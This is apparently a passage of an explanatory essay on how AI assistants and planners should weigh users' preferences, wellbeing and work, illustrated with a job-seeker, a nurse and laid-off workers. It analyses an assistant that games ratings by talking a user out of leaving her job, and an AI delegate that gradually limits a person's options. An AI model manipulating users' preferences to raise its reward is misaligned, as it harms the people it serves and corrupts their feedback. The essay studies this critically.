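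Even Cholbi wants policymakers to arrange a "soft landing", with changes such as shorter working weeks and earlier retirement, so that people can get used to a society with less work. An assistant has a weaker case than a government for discounting what people want, because it can't remove the stigma of not working. If it talked a user out of her job, she would face that stigma alone.

The assistant can still help her examine the desire. Cholbi cites the philosopher Serene Khader's point that adaptive preferences can weaken when people encounter alternatives. The assistant could put her in touch with people who left work in their forties, including some who regret it. If she still wants her job after that, and would want it even if nobody judged her for leaving, the objection is much weaker.

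### What if the assistant changes what she wants?

Meeting early retirees could change what she wants as well as reveal it. Kanwal and Tran argue that just asking people for a preference helps to form it. They also review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were weak beforehand. If the assistant nudges an undecided user into a four-day week, she may grow to like it, and the assistant may then conclude that it had judged her preference correctly.

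Influence of this kind also gives a system a way to score well without being helpful. Carroll and colleagues study it with a model in which the reward function depends on a person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. The system could judge each step by the preferences she has at that step, or judge every step by the preferences she had at the start:

Judged at the time: R_θ0(step 0) + R_θ1(step 1) + R_θ2(step 2) + …

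Judged from the start: R_θ0(step 0) + R_θ0(step 1) + R_θ0(step 2) + …

Suppose a woman wants a new job and rates each month of the next year from −10 to 10. If her assistant helps her search, she spends six months in the old job, which she rates −2 each, and then six in a better one, which she rates 5 each. The assistant could instead persuade her that wanting to leave is childish. She resents this and rates the first month −5, but then comes to accept the old job and rates each of the other eleven months 4. Under her original preferences, she would have rated each of those eleven months −2.

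| What the assistant does | Total judged at the time | Total judged from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her find a new job | 18 | 18 |
| Talks her out of wanting one | 39 | −27 |

An assistant that maximised her ratings as they came in would talk her out of leaving. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly pursue this kind of goal.

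Judging everything by the worker's original preferences removes the assistant's reward for persuading her, but creates what "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" calls "reward lock-in". If a new manager made her job pleasant in March, the assistant would keep pushing her to leave because that is what she wanted in January. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each one either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option. The paper still expresses cautious optimism, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

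A system can also limit a person without persuading her of anything. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI delegate may act on someone's stated objective while gradually making it harder for her to revise it. Suppose the woman told her agent that she wanted to retire early. For ten years it turns down training courses and lets her professional contacts lapse, because neither the courses nor the contacts help her save. She can then retire as planned, but she can no longer easily do anything else.

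Every position has this problem, because a persuasive assistant could change her choices, her considered judgements and her answers about life satisfaction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues at least forbid manipulation in their standards, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say which kinds of influence are legitimate. Some simple protections don't require an answer to that question. The assistant could tell her when it is trying to change her mind, and developers could avoid rewarding it for how satisfied she later becomes with a choice it recommended.

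### Should the lottery winner resign?

Suppose a 45-year-old hospital nurse wins a prize that will pay her full salary, after tax, for life. She used to say she would quit if she ever won. Six months later she is still working, exhausted by night shifts but proud of her ward, and she asks her assistant whether to resign.

| What the assistant follows | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Her choices | Help with whatever she decides, without treating the past six months as a decision |
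| Her informed preference | Correct any mistakes about money, and ask what she would want after hearing how other people fared |
| Momentary affect | Recommend resigning, or at least giving up night shifts |
| Life satisfaction | Lean towards staying, unless she has something else to be proud of |
| Standards of a good assistant | Set out the options and help her decide, without ranking them |
| Keeping options open | Suggest unpaid leave, and keep her nursing licence valid |

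All of these allow the assistant to check that the prize will last for life and to ask whether she could drop the night shifts, but none gives it a good reason to send a resignation letter she hasn't asked for. If she could drop the night shifts, she might have better days and keep the job she is proud of, which would mostly remove the conflict between affect and life satisfaction.

They disagree if the hospital refuses both leave and daytime work. An assistant that maximised momentary affect would advise her to go, and one that maximised life satisfaction might advise her to stay. One that followed her choices or the standards of a good assistant would leave the decision to her, which isn't much use if she has just asked for a recommendation. A human adviser might say which option the evidence seems to favour and why, while making clear that she could reasonably disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues'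 assistant could not do that, because it stays agnostic about what is best.

They also lead to different actions if she comes home at dawn after a terrible shift and tells the assistant to resign for her immediately. An assistant that strictly respected her choice would send the letter. One that followed her informed preference would ask her to sleep first, and so would one that was keeping her options open. If she repeats the instruction after a night's sleep, refusing is much harder to defend, even for an assistant that expects her to regret it.

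### Cash or guaranteed jobs?

Suppose a regional government uses an AI system to plan support for 100 people who lost their jobs when a factory closed. The government has $3 million a year. It can pay each person $30,000 in cash, or create jobs at the same wage, which cost $40,000 each because they need supervisors and equipment. The budget covers cash for all 100 people or jobs for 75.

A planner that maximised momentary affect would choose cash, which reaches more people and spares them the working day. One that maximised life satisfaction would choose the 75 jobs only if each job raised a person's satisfaction by more than 1.33 times as much as cash would. The Rohingya experiment is a reason to think that work can do more for wellbeing than the same sum in cash, but we can't use a result from a refugee camp to estimate how much more it would do in a factory town.

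Respect for choice suggests offering both jobs and cash and letting people pick. If half chose jobs, the plan would cost $3.5 million, so someone would have to go without or everyone would have to accept less. The choices also affect other people. If 90 of the 100 took jobs, the ten who took cash would probably face more disapproval than if half the town had taken it. A planner that followed informed preferences would have people try a job for a month or two before choosing, which would make their choices better evidence but wouldn't fix the budget shortfall.

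Cholbi's argument counts against the guaranteed jobs, because he wants governments to separate income from work and make work less central to social standing. Supporters of the jobs could answer that the laid-off workers have to live in the town as it is. A cautious planner would start with small versions of both schemes, though neither is easy to reverse. Closing the jobs programme would lay the workers off again, and ten years of living on cash payments could make a person hard to employ.

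Standards designed for an assistant don't carry over to a planner, which serves many people who disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against building a system to maximise everyone's combined preferences. They say that comparing one person's gain with another's requires a moral justification that the preferences don't provide, that the calculation is intractable, and that the project would concentrate a dangerous amount of power. They propose that the people affected negotiate rules instead. The laid-off workers might agree, for instance, that nobody should lose the cash by refusing a job, and that people with dependants should get priority for the jobs.

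Most of the positions could accept a plan like that, with a basic payment for everyone and jobs for those who want them most. A planner that maximised life satisfaction might instead make the cash conditional on working, if it predicted that reluctant workers would be glad to have their jobs a year later. A planner that maximised momentary affect would have a reason to scrap the jobs, even for people who had asked for them. The nurse can ignore her assistant if it reasons like this, but the laid-off workers can't ignore the planner, so they have a stronger claim to a say in its rules before it starts.
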